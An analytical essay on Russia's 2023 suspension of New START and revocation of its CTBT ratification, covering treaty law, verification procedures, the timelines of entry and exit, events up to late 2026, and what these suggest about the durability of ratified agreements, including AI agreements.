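# Russia's 2023 suspension of New START and revocation of its CTBT ratification, and what they imply for AI agreements

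## What the two treaties required and what ratification means

A state that has signed a treaty formally accepts its obligations by ratifying it. Sceptics say ratification gives little protection against a rival power leaving quickly, and cite two Russian acts of 2023. In February, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons. In November, it revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions.

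The claim matters for any AI agreement between rival powers because a ratified treaty takes longer to conclude than an executive agreement, a binding international agreement that the United States can make without a two-thirds Senate vote. The delay is worthwhile only if ratification brings some benefit, and the most obvious possible benefit is a longer-lasting agreement.

### From signature to entry into force

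Signing a treaty settles its text and commits the signatory to little more than not defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The word "ratification" is used for two acts that people often confuse. A legislature usually approves the treaty, and the government then delivers a document called the instrument of ratification to the other party or to a depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's papers. In international law, ratification means the second act. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on law of treaties* (2010) reprints the 1969 convention that codifies treaty law, and Article 2 of that convention defines ratification as the international act by which a state establishes, towards other states, its consent to be bound by a treaty.

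A treaty binds its parties only once it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for that, so a ratified treaty may not yet bind anyone. New START would enter into force when the United States and Russia exchanged instruments of ratification. They signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force just under ten months later, on 5 February 2011 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*, 2026).

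*Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's commentary for the Senate, lists provisions that both sides applied provisionally from the day of signature. They included the ban on interfering with each other's satellites and the rules for the treaty's consultative commission. Reductions and inspections had to wait until the treaty entered into force. States that choose a treaty that needs ratification can therefore apply some of it at once, though in this case the provisions applied early were the less demanding ones.

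### Treaties and executive agreements

Americans use "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do. Under the US Constitution, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty, but can bind the country without that vote through an executive agreement. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as any written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A foreign government that breaks an executive agreement with the United States therefore breaks international law, even though the Senate never voted on the agreement.

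Russia's legal duties under New START would have been the same if the treaty had been an executive agreement on the American side. So if Senate approval makes a rival more likely to keep to an agreement, it must do so indirectly, for instance by showing the rival that the American commitment will outlast one president. How approval might affect the United States' own readiness to leave is a separate question. The 2023 suspension shows that a ratified treaty can lose one party's cooperation. But no executive agreement with the same limits ran alongside New START during the war in Ukraine, so the suspension can't show whether an unratified agreement would have lost that cooperation sooner, or by how much.

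A third legal form is the non-binding political commitment, a promise whose breach has political consequences but violates no law. It is sometimes a president's only quick option in nuclear arms control. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it attached a statement that further arms reduction agreements may be made only through the treaty power. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) quotes that statement and adds that the executive branch may still pursue non-binding commitments, which may need no Senate action.

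The Senate can have little say in later decisions under a treaty it has approved. According to the 2010 commentary for senators, an agreement to extend New START would not be submitted to the Senate. The United States and Russia agreed to the extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, and Russia suspended its participation during the extension.

### Three ways of leaving

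Withdrawal means leaving a treaty under its own exit clause, usually after a period of notice. Suspension is a state's declaration that it will stop performing a treaty's obligations while remaining a party. De-ratification means taking back a ratification. Governments choose among these words carefully. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that when President Putin announced the suspension of New START, he added that Russia was not withdrawing.

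New START's articles contain a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause. The closest provision, in the treaty's long technical protocol, let a party temporarily exempt facilities from inspection in exceptional circumstances. The American commentary gives as examples an air base supporting military operations and a site damaged by a natural disaster, and records an understanding that such exemptions would be infrequent. Russia used this provision in August 2022 to exempt all its facilities from inspection at once. It is disputed whether general international law gave Russia a right to suspend that the treaty did not. International law also permits countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in proportionate response to another state's breach. The United States described its own later refusals to share data as countermeasures.

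De-ratification is the most unusual of the three. Kuramitsu, in *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2023), found no precedent for it under the CTBT, but there are a few under other treaties. *Palestine's withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, cites Italy and Luxembourg, which ratified the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement in 1999 and 2000, withdrew their ratifications, and ratified again in 2003 together with other EU members. The parallel with Russia is weak because the two countries withdrew in order to rejoin with the others.

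### New START

Article II of the treaty, whose text the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) hosts as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set three central limits for each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together

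Each side had seven years from entry into force to meet these limits, and both announced that they had done so by 5 February 2018. For each missile, the parties counted the mounted re-entry vehicles, each of which carries one warhead back through the atmosphere. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although the Arms Control Association puts a bomber's maximum load at 16 to 20. Each side could therefore have more than 1,550 usable weapons without breaching the treaty.

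The third limit, the cap of 800, was meant to restrict the stock of spare launchers, because negotiators worried that a party could keep spares in storage and bring them out quickly. The usual measure of this danger is breakout time, the time a state needs after it stops complying to gain an advantage that matters. The treaty did not limit stored warheads, and the Congressional Research Service notes that both countries hold reserve warheads they could load onto existing missiles.

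The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) reports critics' view that Russia was likely to reduce its forces with or without an agreement. Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, supports that view for missiles and bombers but not for warheads. Russia had 540 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the limit of 700, and 759 launchers and bombers, against a limit of 800. But it declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. If the treaty was constraining Russia in 2022, it was most likely by limiting the number of warheads on each missile.

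The number of deployed warheads is the hardest to check from a distance. Each party could monitor the other with its national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors), and Article X forbade the other to interfere with them or to hide treaty-limited weapons from them. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so the treaty relied on declarations and site visits for that count.

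New START required each side to give the other a full database of its forces and update it every six months. Between updates, each side had to report most changes within five days, such as a missile leaving its silo for maintenance. It also had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the other side's satellites could observe the departure. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. The five-day rule did not cover changes in warhead numbers, so the other side could learn of them only from the six-monthly updates or an inspection.

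Each side could carry out eighteen inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice but normally named the site only after its team had landed, within four hours. At a missile or submarine base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. The hosts could cover the vehicles to protect their design, as long as the number stayed visible, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was non-nuclear. One missile per visit is a small sample, but it could still deter cheating because the host did not know beforehand which base or missile the team would pick.

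Disputes went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a confidential body of the two governments that had to meet at least twice a year unless both agreed otherwise. Either side could raise a compliance question there. The commission could also agree on technical changes to the protocol without a formal amendment.

Both sides used these procedures heavily. By 1 February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notifications, close to six a day over twelve years, held 19 sessions of the commission, and carried out 328 inspections. Both had stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Each side was allowed eighteen inspections a year, or 324 between them over the nine preceding years, so each had evidently used practically its whole quota.

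Under Article XIV, New START ran for ten years and could be extended once, by at most five years. The parties used the full extension, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Either party could withdraw earlier if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to notify the other party and state what the events were. The treaty would then end three months after the other party received the notice, unless the notice named a later date.

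New START guaranteed each side only three months' notice of withdrawal, so any complaint about rapid exit should be measured against that period. Ratification did not determine the length of the notice period, since negotiators could have written three months, or three years, into an executive agreement. When Russia suspended the treaty, it stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges without giving even that notice, though it said it would keep to the central limits.

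### The CTBT

New START had been in force for twelve years when Russia suspended it. The CTBT opened for signature in September 1996 but has never entered into force, and the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), a collection of treaty texts, still lists it as not in force. The suspension therefore bears on whether a binding treaty with working inspections keeps a party meeting its obligations. The revocation shows only that a state can withdraw its consent to a treaty that does not yet bind it. It removed no prohibition then in force under the CTBT, so only the suspension should be counted as a broken treaty.

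Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires each party not to carry out any nuclear explosion, for weapons or any other purpose, and to prevent one anywhere under its control. The treaty's Article XIV delays entry into force until 180 days after 44 listed states have all ratified, which gives each of them a veto. The drafters wanted to include every state with the means to build a bomb, so they listed the members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of power or research reactors.

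In 2000, Russia became the 29th of the 44 states whose ratification is required for the CTBT to enter into force to ratify it, according to *Russian Federation ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. By October 2023 the treaty had 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, according to *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2023), by the CTBTO's head. Eight of the 44 had still not ratified: China, the United States, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Russia's revocation raised that number to nine, though NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* gives eight, apparently omitting Russia. The treaty was not close to entering into force before the revocation, which moved it further away.

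A preparatory commission already runs the CTBT's monitoring network, although the treaty is not yet in force. More than 300 stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions, or sample the air for radioactive traces, and Kuramitsu counts 30 of them on Russian soil. *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty*, from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), explains that Russia's 2023 law removed only the ratification article from its 2000 law and kept the provisions on cooperation with the network. On-site inspections need the approval of a 51-member Executive Council that will exist only once the treaty is in force, so no state could have demanded one in Russia even before it revoked its ratification in November 2023.

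The CTBT has no expiry date. Like New START, it allows a party to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but the party must give six months' notice to every other party and to the UN Security Council. Russia withdrew its instrument of ratification without using that clause. Its foreign minister notified the UN Secretary-General in a letter of 2 November 2023, which also confirmed that Russia remained a signatory. The United Nations' notice *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023) records the withdrawal as effective on 3 November.

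## The record of Russia's decisions and the responses to them

The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020, and the inspections never resumed. When Russia suspended the treaty almost three years later, in February 2023, it therefore ended only what remained of the verification system, chiefly the data updates and notifications. How quickly Russia stopped participating depends on whether one counts from the pause or the suspension.

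### From the inspection pause to the suspension

The pause lasted until June 2022, when the United States decided not to renew it. Russia had invaded Ukraine four months earlier, and the Biden administration had responded by breaking off the strategic stability dialogue, the two governments' regular talks on nuclear arms. On 8 August the United States notified Russia that it intended to conduct an inspection, and within a day Russia exempted all its facilities from inspections. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, Russia argued that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from flying to the United States, so that only the Americans could inspect. Russia also said it was "fully committed" to the treaty.

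There was some reason to take that assurance seriously. In the same month, at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), both governments were prepared to accept a text committing them to implement New START in full and negotiate a successor before it expired. Russia blocked the final document over a reference to Ukraine, so the conference never adopted the text.

The treaty's consultative commission was due to meet in Cairo in late November 2022, for the first time in a year, and the delegations expected to discuss inspections. Russia called off the session at the last minute. Bugos (2023) reported in *Russia Suspends New START* that the decision came from "the political level", and the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman blamed the state of relations with Washington. The treaty's protocol required a session within 45 days of the date first requested, but Russia would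 not agree to a new date.

In January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with New START because it had refused inspections and failed to hold the commission session. The department did not accuse Russia of exceeding the treaty's central limits, and it judged that the non-compliance did not threaten American national security. On 1 February its spokesperson said Russia could return to compliance by admitting inspectors and attending a meeting.

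Russia rejected the finding on 8 February and reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to New START. Thirteen days later, Putin suspended the treaty. Russia's conduct since August was therefore a better guide to what it would do than its official assurances. The Biden administration had thought Putin might go further and announce a complete withdrawal, according to a report in The Guardian cited in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023).

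Putin announced the suspension on 21 February in his address to parliament. Both chambers approved it the next day. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that Putin signed the suspension into law on 28 February and that the law took effect on publication the same day. The law left it to the president to decide whether to resume participation.

### Russia's reasons

The Foreign Ministry's main argument was that the United States was openly seeking a "strategic defeat" of Russia in the war in Ukraine. It said this was contrary to the principles in New START's preamble and was a fundamental change of circumstances since the signing. Ukraine had also tried to strike some of the facilities that American inspectors wanted to visit, and Moscow alleged that it did so with American technical help and intelligence. Moscow called a request to inspect those facilities "openly cynical".

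Russia also had an older, technical complaint about 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States had converted them so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons and would not count towards the treaty's limits. Russia said it could not confirm the conversions and accused the United States of a material breach. The United States declared 800 launchers and bombers in March 2023, the most the treaty allowed, so counting the 97 disputed items would have brought its total to 897. The State Department replied that it had exhibited the converted equipment and that Russia could examine it as the treaty provided.

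The Biden administration answered that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed, that their designated aircraft had usable routes, and that they could also take commercial flights. It also maintained that the war in Ukraine did not excuse Russia from its obligations.

Putin's terms for returning to New START are the best evidence of why Russia suspended it. According to Bugos, Putin wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and wanted France and Britain included in arms control talks. Neither demand concerned visas or converted launch tubes. Russia had also agreed to the 2021 extension while the conversion dispute was unresolved. Heather Williams, an arms control specialist whom Bugos quotes, thought Russia had probably tried and failed to use New START as leverage over American support for Ukraine. Andrey Baklitskiy, another specialist, called the suspension "a political decision".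 The record supports their views and suggests that clearer rules on conversions or inspectors' travel would not have saved the treaty's verification.

The suspension was partial. The Foreign Ministry promised that Russia would observe the central limits until the treaty expired. It also said Russia would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required. These notifications help prevent a test launch from looking like an attack. But Russia stopped the verification that let the United States check whether it was observing the limits.

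### The American response

President Biden called the suspension a "big mistake". Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States remained ready to discuss strategic arms with Russia at any time, whatever else was happening between them. In mid-March the State Department declared the suspension legally invalid. In its view, Russia was still bound by the treaty and was committing new breaches.

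The United States then withdrew its own cooperation in stages. Russia did not deliver the data update due in March 2023, and on 28 March the United States announced that it would withhold its own. It kept sending notifications even though Russia had stopped, and in May it voluntarily published the totals for its forces, which included 1,419 deployed warheads. In June it stopped the day-to-day notifications. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, explained that Russia should not enjoy the benefits of a treaty it refused to abide by.

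American officials described these steps as proportionate and reversible, and said they were meant to bring Russia back into compliance. They had little chance of doing so, because they withheld American data and inspections that Russia had already shown it would forgo. With a stronger response, such as exceeding the limits, the United States would have lost the part of the treaty that Russia was still promising to observe. In June, Sullivan instead offered Russia and China arms control talks without preconditions. Both reportedly refused.

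The dispute also made another ratified treaty less likely. Republican members of Congress called Biden's agreement to the 2021 extension naive and argued for stronger nuclear forces. Three Democratic committee chairs, who had long supported arms control with Russia, warned on 1 February that compliance with New START would be "critical to Senate consideration" of any future treaty. A state that breaks a ratified treaty can therefore expect a harder ratification vote on the next one, which deters it only if it wants another treaty.

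### The revocation of the CTBT ratification

Putin raised the test ban in Sochi on 5 October 2023, at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual foreign policy conference. Asked whether Russia would resume nuclear testing, he said he was not ready to say whether it needed to. He then raised an old complaint that the United States had never ratified the CTBT, which Russia had ratified in 2000, and said Russia could give a "tit-for-tat response".

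Parliament passed the bill within weeks. Kuramitsu reported that the lower house approved it by 415 votes to none on 17 October and the upper house by 156 to none on 25 October, and that Putin signed it on 2 November. Vyacheslav Volodin, the lower house's speaker, presented the vote as a response to American irresponsibility about global security.

The argument about mirroring the United States described the situation accurately. Once the law was in force, both countries had signed the CTBT, neither had a ratification in place, and each said it was observing a voluntary moratorium on nuclear explosions. The argument was weaker as a reason for acting in 2023, because the imbalance had existed for 23 years and had done Russia little harm, since the treaty was not in force. Relations with Washington had changed, however, and Kuramitsu attributes the law to tensions over the war in Ukraine.

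Russia's revocation of its CTBT ratification reveals a weakness in treaties that states ratify one at a time. A state that ratifies early can later cite others' failure to ratify as grounds for withdrawing its own consent. Neither side had that excuse under New START, because both became bound on the same day.

Russian officials insisted that nothing would change in practice. Vladimir Yermakov, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said the day before the first vote that Russia did not intend to resume testing. He repeated Putin's position from February that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. But on 10 October Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov had accused the United States of making preparations at its test site in Nevada, which the State Department denied. Satellite images showed construction at the old American, Russian and Chinese test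 sites.

Outside Russia, opinions differed on how much the revocation mattered. The State Department said that it needlessly endangered the global norm against nuclear explosions, and Canada told a UN meeting that it undermined the treaty's objective. A commentary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued instead that the risk would stay about the same because Russia's incentives, doctrine and forces had not changed. Events so far fit the commentary's view better, since Russia's declared policy on testing is the same in 2026 as before the revocation.

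### How long entry and exit took

| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| New START, from signature to entry into force | 8 April 2010 to 5 February 2011 | 303 |
| New START, from Biden's inauguration to the five-year extension | 20 January to 3 February 2021 | 14 |
| New START, from Russia's exemption of its facilities to the suspension law | 8 August 2022 to 28 February 2023 | 204 |
| New START, from Putin's announcement to the suspension law | 21 to 28 February 2023 | 7 |
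| CTBT, from Putin's remarks to the law revoking ratification | 5 October to 2 November 2023 | 28 |

The sceptics' case rests on the first and fourth rows. Bringing New START into force took 303 days, about 43 times as long as the seven days it took to suspend it. Suspension could have been even faster, because Russian law lets the president suspend a treaty in an emergency and submit a bill to parliament afterwards. Parliament did not slow the president down on either treaty. The lower house voted unanimously both times, and nobody in the upper house voted against the CTBT law.

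The ratio still makes the treaty's failure look more sudden than it was. Counted from August 2022, when Russia first refused an inspection the United States had requested, the exit took 204 days. The United States had more than six months to see that cooperation was breaking down, though it could do little about it.

Withdrawing from New START would have ended its central limits by late May 2023. By suspending its participation instead, Russia left the treaty in existence for almost three more years, and both governments said they would keep to the limits. Russia stopped providing information very quickly but continued to promise restraint for as long as the treaty lasted. For a rival worried about sudden cheating, losing the information may be worse than losing the promise, since the promise is harder to check without it.

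The 14 days in the second row make the other half of the comparison less clear-cut. Late in 2020, the first Trump administration offered a short extension of New START if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. According to *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, Biden agreed to the full five years two weeks after taking office. The two governments could act quickly because both wanted the extension and the text already existed. It also helped that the extension needed no Senate vote, and the sceptics are right that ratification takes time.

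### Statements on nuclear testing since October 2025

The conditional promises on testing came under strain on 29 October 2025, when Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein, two arms control specialists, pointed out in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing nuclear weapons and already does so in many ways. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

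If Trump did mean nuclear explosions, other countries would likely have followed with their own tests. The experts Losey (2025) consulted for Defense News, in *Experts*, agreed that they would, and that testing would give them a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. If they are right, the United States has a reason not to test that does not depend on the CTBT.

Russia has used the announcement to cast the United States as the threat to the CTBT, reversing the roles of 2023. In July 2026 Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called American talk of testing an alarming signal that Washington meant to disregard the treaty while making false accusations against other countries, according to *Захарова назвала тревожным сигналом заявления США о возможных ядерных испытаниях* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 24 September, thirty years after the CTBT opened for signature,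 she went further and called Trump's instruction a direct threat to the moratorium. RT's *Захарова* (2026) also reports her saying that Russia was still observing its own moratorium. She blamed Washington for keeping the treaty from entering into force, and the headline of RT's *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares* (2026) reports Moscow's warning that American tests would force it to respond.

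Russia's withdrawal of its own ratification weakens Zakharova's complaint about the CTBT's entry into force. Her description of Russian policy matches what Putin and Yermakov said in 2023, that Russia would not test unless the United States did so first. These are official statements, mostly relayed by state media, so they are evidence of what Russia wants others to believe about its policy but cannot establish what happens at its test site.

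American suspicion has meanwhile turned towards China. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a US experiment in which engineers set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. In a decoupled test, the device explodes inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock that reaches distant seismometers. The experiment was meant to improve detection of the secret tests that China is alleged to be conducting. Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" makes such allegations important, because if the United States will do whatever others do, a suspected foreign test could be enough to end its restraint.

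### The expiry of New START

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides observe New START's central limits for one more year after the treaty expired. The offer was informal and did not include verification. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, as the Russian Foreign Ministry confirmed on 4 February 2026. The treaty expired the next day. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that Trump wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead.

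The United States objected to what New START left out. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February that a new agreement would have to take account of all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START never covered, and of the growth of China's arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador replied that his country would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage and urged Washington to respond positively to Putin's offer. American policy was not entirely consistent, since Trump had told The New York Times in January that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese, while another State Department official was promoting multilateral talks in mid-February.

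Axios reported on 5 February that American and Russian negotiators, meeting in Abu Dhabi about the war in Ukraine, had discussed observing New START's limits informally for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that they had discussed arms control and said that both sides saw the need to start talks soon. But Isachenkov (2026), in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, quotes him as saying that any extension would have to be formal, and that an informal one was "hard to imagine". American officials did not confirm the discussions, and Axios noted that neither president had approved an arrangement. At most, negotiators discussed an informal understanding, and there is no sign that either government adopted one. The Abu Dhabi talks did produce an agreement to restore high-level military contact, which had lapsed in 2021.

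Russia then adopted something close to the informal arrangement that Peskov had found hard to imagine. On 11 February its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to believe the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. Neither side was legally bound by the limits at that point, and there were no inspections or data exchanges to check compliance. Each government had only its expectation that the other would respond in kind.

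Both countries could exceed the limits, though not immediately. The American bombers' weapons are in storage, many of them at the bomber bases, and FAS estimates that crews could load them within days or weeks. Adding warheads to American submarine missiles would take many months, because each submarine has to return to port in turn, and reloading 50 empty American missile silos would probably take several years. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded everything they could, each arsenal would nearly double, but FAS considers this highly unlikely.

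Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations for New START, told a Senate committee two days before the expiry that the United States should be wary of starting such a race. She warned that if it ignored Putin's offer and began to add warheads, Russia could quickly pull ahead. Congress had already taken a small step towards adding warheads. A law of July 2025 provided $62 million to help reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with New START, with the work to begin after 1 March 2026.

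### No negotiations by autumn 2026

Six months after New START expired, talks on a replacement had not begun. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August 2026 that Washington had declined a dialogue under current conditions (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Its source added that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

Each government blames the other. At the Valdai conference on 1 October 2026, Putin said that Russia was not against talks on strategic weapons but had received no answer to its proposals, according to Vedomosti's *Путин* (2026). He also said there that the United States, not Russia, had left the arms control agreements, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия не вышла из соглашения по сдерживанию гонки вооружений, заявил Путин* (2026). The United States did withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range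 Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. For New START, Putin's claim depends on his distinction between suspending a treaty and withdrawing from it.

Putin's complaint that his offer went unanswered is fair, but his government has set demanding terms for broader talks. Two days before the treaty expired, Ryabkov said that a dialogue on strategic stability would require far-reaching changes in overall American policy towards Russia. Russia was again refusing, in more general terms than in February 2023, to discuss nuclear limits separately from its other disputes with the United States. On 20 October 2026 Ryabkov said that he saw no basis for resuming the dialogue. According to Mironov (2026), in *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*, contacts on arms control had shrunk to occasional meetings of senior officials at the United Nations and similar gatherings.

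A month later, on 19 November 2026, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, held a summit in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration. In the last point, as printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

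Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) confirms the wording and adds that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. In a press conference transcribed in Ivanov's *Владимир Путин*, Putin said the result on several key subjects was a mutual understanding, if not an agreement. The declaration is therefore the weakest kind of political commitment, since it sets no limits and gives the parties no way to check on one another.

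The leaders' remarks went further than the text they agreed. Trump said that the three countries were uniquely placed to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use, and Putin spoke of a joint responsibility for international peace, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump also conceded that giving up nuclear weapons was not easy. Xi said that "every effort must be made to prevent nuclear war" and called for adherence to the NPT, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he also called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons and their elimination, comparing them to a sword of Damocles over humanity.

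Xi has called for abolishing nuclear weapons, yet China refuses to negotiate limits on them. China cites the size of its arsenal, which Associated Press puts at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. As long as the United States wants China in the next treaty and China declines, a bilateral replacement for New START depends on whether Trump is willing to go ahead without China.

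Moscow lowered expectations within a day. On 20 November, Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying that a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control would begin, either with the United States alone or among the three powers (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). He allowed that the leaders' talks might bring a detailed discussion closer, but added that it would be rash to treat nuclear weapons as the whole of strategic stability when new kinds of weapons were appearing.

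## What international and domestic law allowed

Russia claimed two legal grounds for suspending New START: that the United States had materially breached the treaty, and that circumstances had changed fundamentally since the two countries signed it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties recognises both grounds. Russia is a party to the convention, but the United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it (Chatham House, *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech*, 2023). Lawyers still judge the suspension by the convention because they regard most of its rules on leaving treaties as customary international law, which also applies to states that have not joined.

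### The claim of material breach

The parties to a treaty may suspend it if they all agree or if the treaty allows it. New START had no suspension clause and the United States did not agree, so Russia needed a ground in the general law of treaties. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows one party to a bilateral treaty to terminate it, or suspend all or part of it, if the other commits a material breach. A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose.

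If Russia's complaint about the converted American launch tubes and bombers had been correct, the violation would have met that definition, because the treaty's main purpose was to enforce its caps and the disputed items would have put the United States over one of them. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) rejected the complaint and added that the two sides had already agreed on extra voluntary measures for the launch tubes, as Russia had publicly acknowledged.

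Russia could have sent inspectors to check, but it had not announced an inspection since 25 February 2020, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). The pandemic pause explains much of that gap, though the United States had been ready to receive Russian teams since June 2022.

The same gap weakens Russia's other allegation of breach, that American restrictions had kept its inspectors away. The explanatory note to the suspension bill relied on this allegation, accusing the United States of "purposefully evading" its inspection duties, as quoted in Interfax's *Russian State Duma adopts bill suspending fulfillment of New START*. But Russia had not tried to send a team, so it would struggle to prove that the United States would have turned one away.

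No court could settle the dispute. The Vienna Convention offers conciliation for disputes of this kind that last more than a year, but that procedure did not apply to the United States, which is not a party to the convention. New START had its own consultative commission, but Russia called off the session planned for November 2022. The U.S. State Department said the agenda for that session included every topic Russia had named. Russia's claim of breach is therefore unproven, and Russia passed up the two procedures that might have produced evidence for it.

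### The claim of changed circumstances

Article 62 sets a much harder test. A state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state that meets these conditions may either suspend the treaty or leave it.

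Russia argued that the essential basis of New START was the "mutual trust, openness, predictability, and cooperation" named in its preamble, and that an American policy of inflicting strategic defeat on Russia had destroyed that basis. But rivals agree to inspections because they do not fully trust each other. If hostility were enough to release them, arms control treaties would lapse when they were most useful. Article 63 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also counts against Russia's argument, since it provides that even breaking off diplomatic relations leaves a treaty's obligations in place unless the treaty cannot work without such relations.

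Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who both helped negotiate New START, concluded that American aid to Ukraine did not affect the basis of the treaty or transform the obligations under it (reported in Parsie 2024, *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*). Their argument is persuasive for the central limits, because Russia had to keep to the same numbers as before and promised to do so even while suspending its participation.

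Russia has a stronger case on inspections. Admitting American inspectors to bases that Ukraine was attacking, allegedly with the help of American intelligence, was more dangerous in 2023 than in 2011. The State Department answered that the treaty let each side protect its inspected facilities. Russia could also have claimed temporary exemptions for the bases under threat. Instead it exempted every base open to inspection, which is hard to justify by the danger to a few.

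Article 62 also bars a state from relying on a change of circumstances that results from its own breach of an obligation to another party to the treaty, even if that obligation arises outside the treaty. The American policy Russia complained about was a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia owes every UN member compliance with the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Russia says it acted in self-defence and would deny that it breached this obligation. If the invasion was unlawful, as most governments hold, Russia probably could not invoke Article 62 even if it met the other conditions.

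### The notice that Russia avoided

Even a state with a good ground must follow the procedure in Article 65. It must notify the other party in writing of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If the other party objects, the two must seek a settlement by peaceful means.

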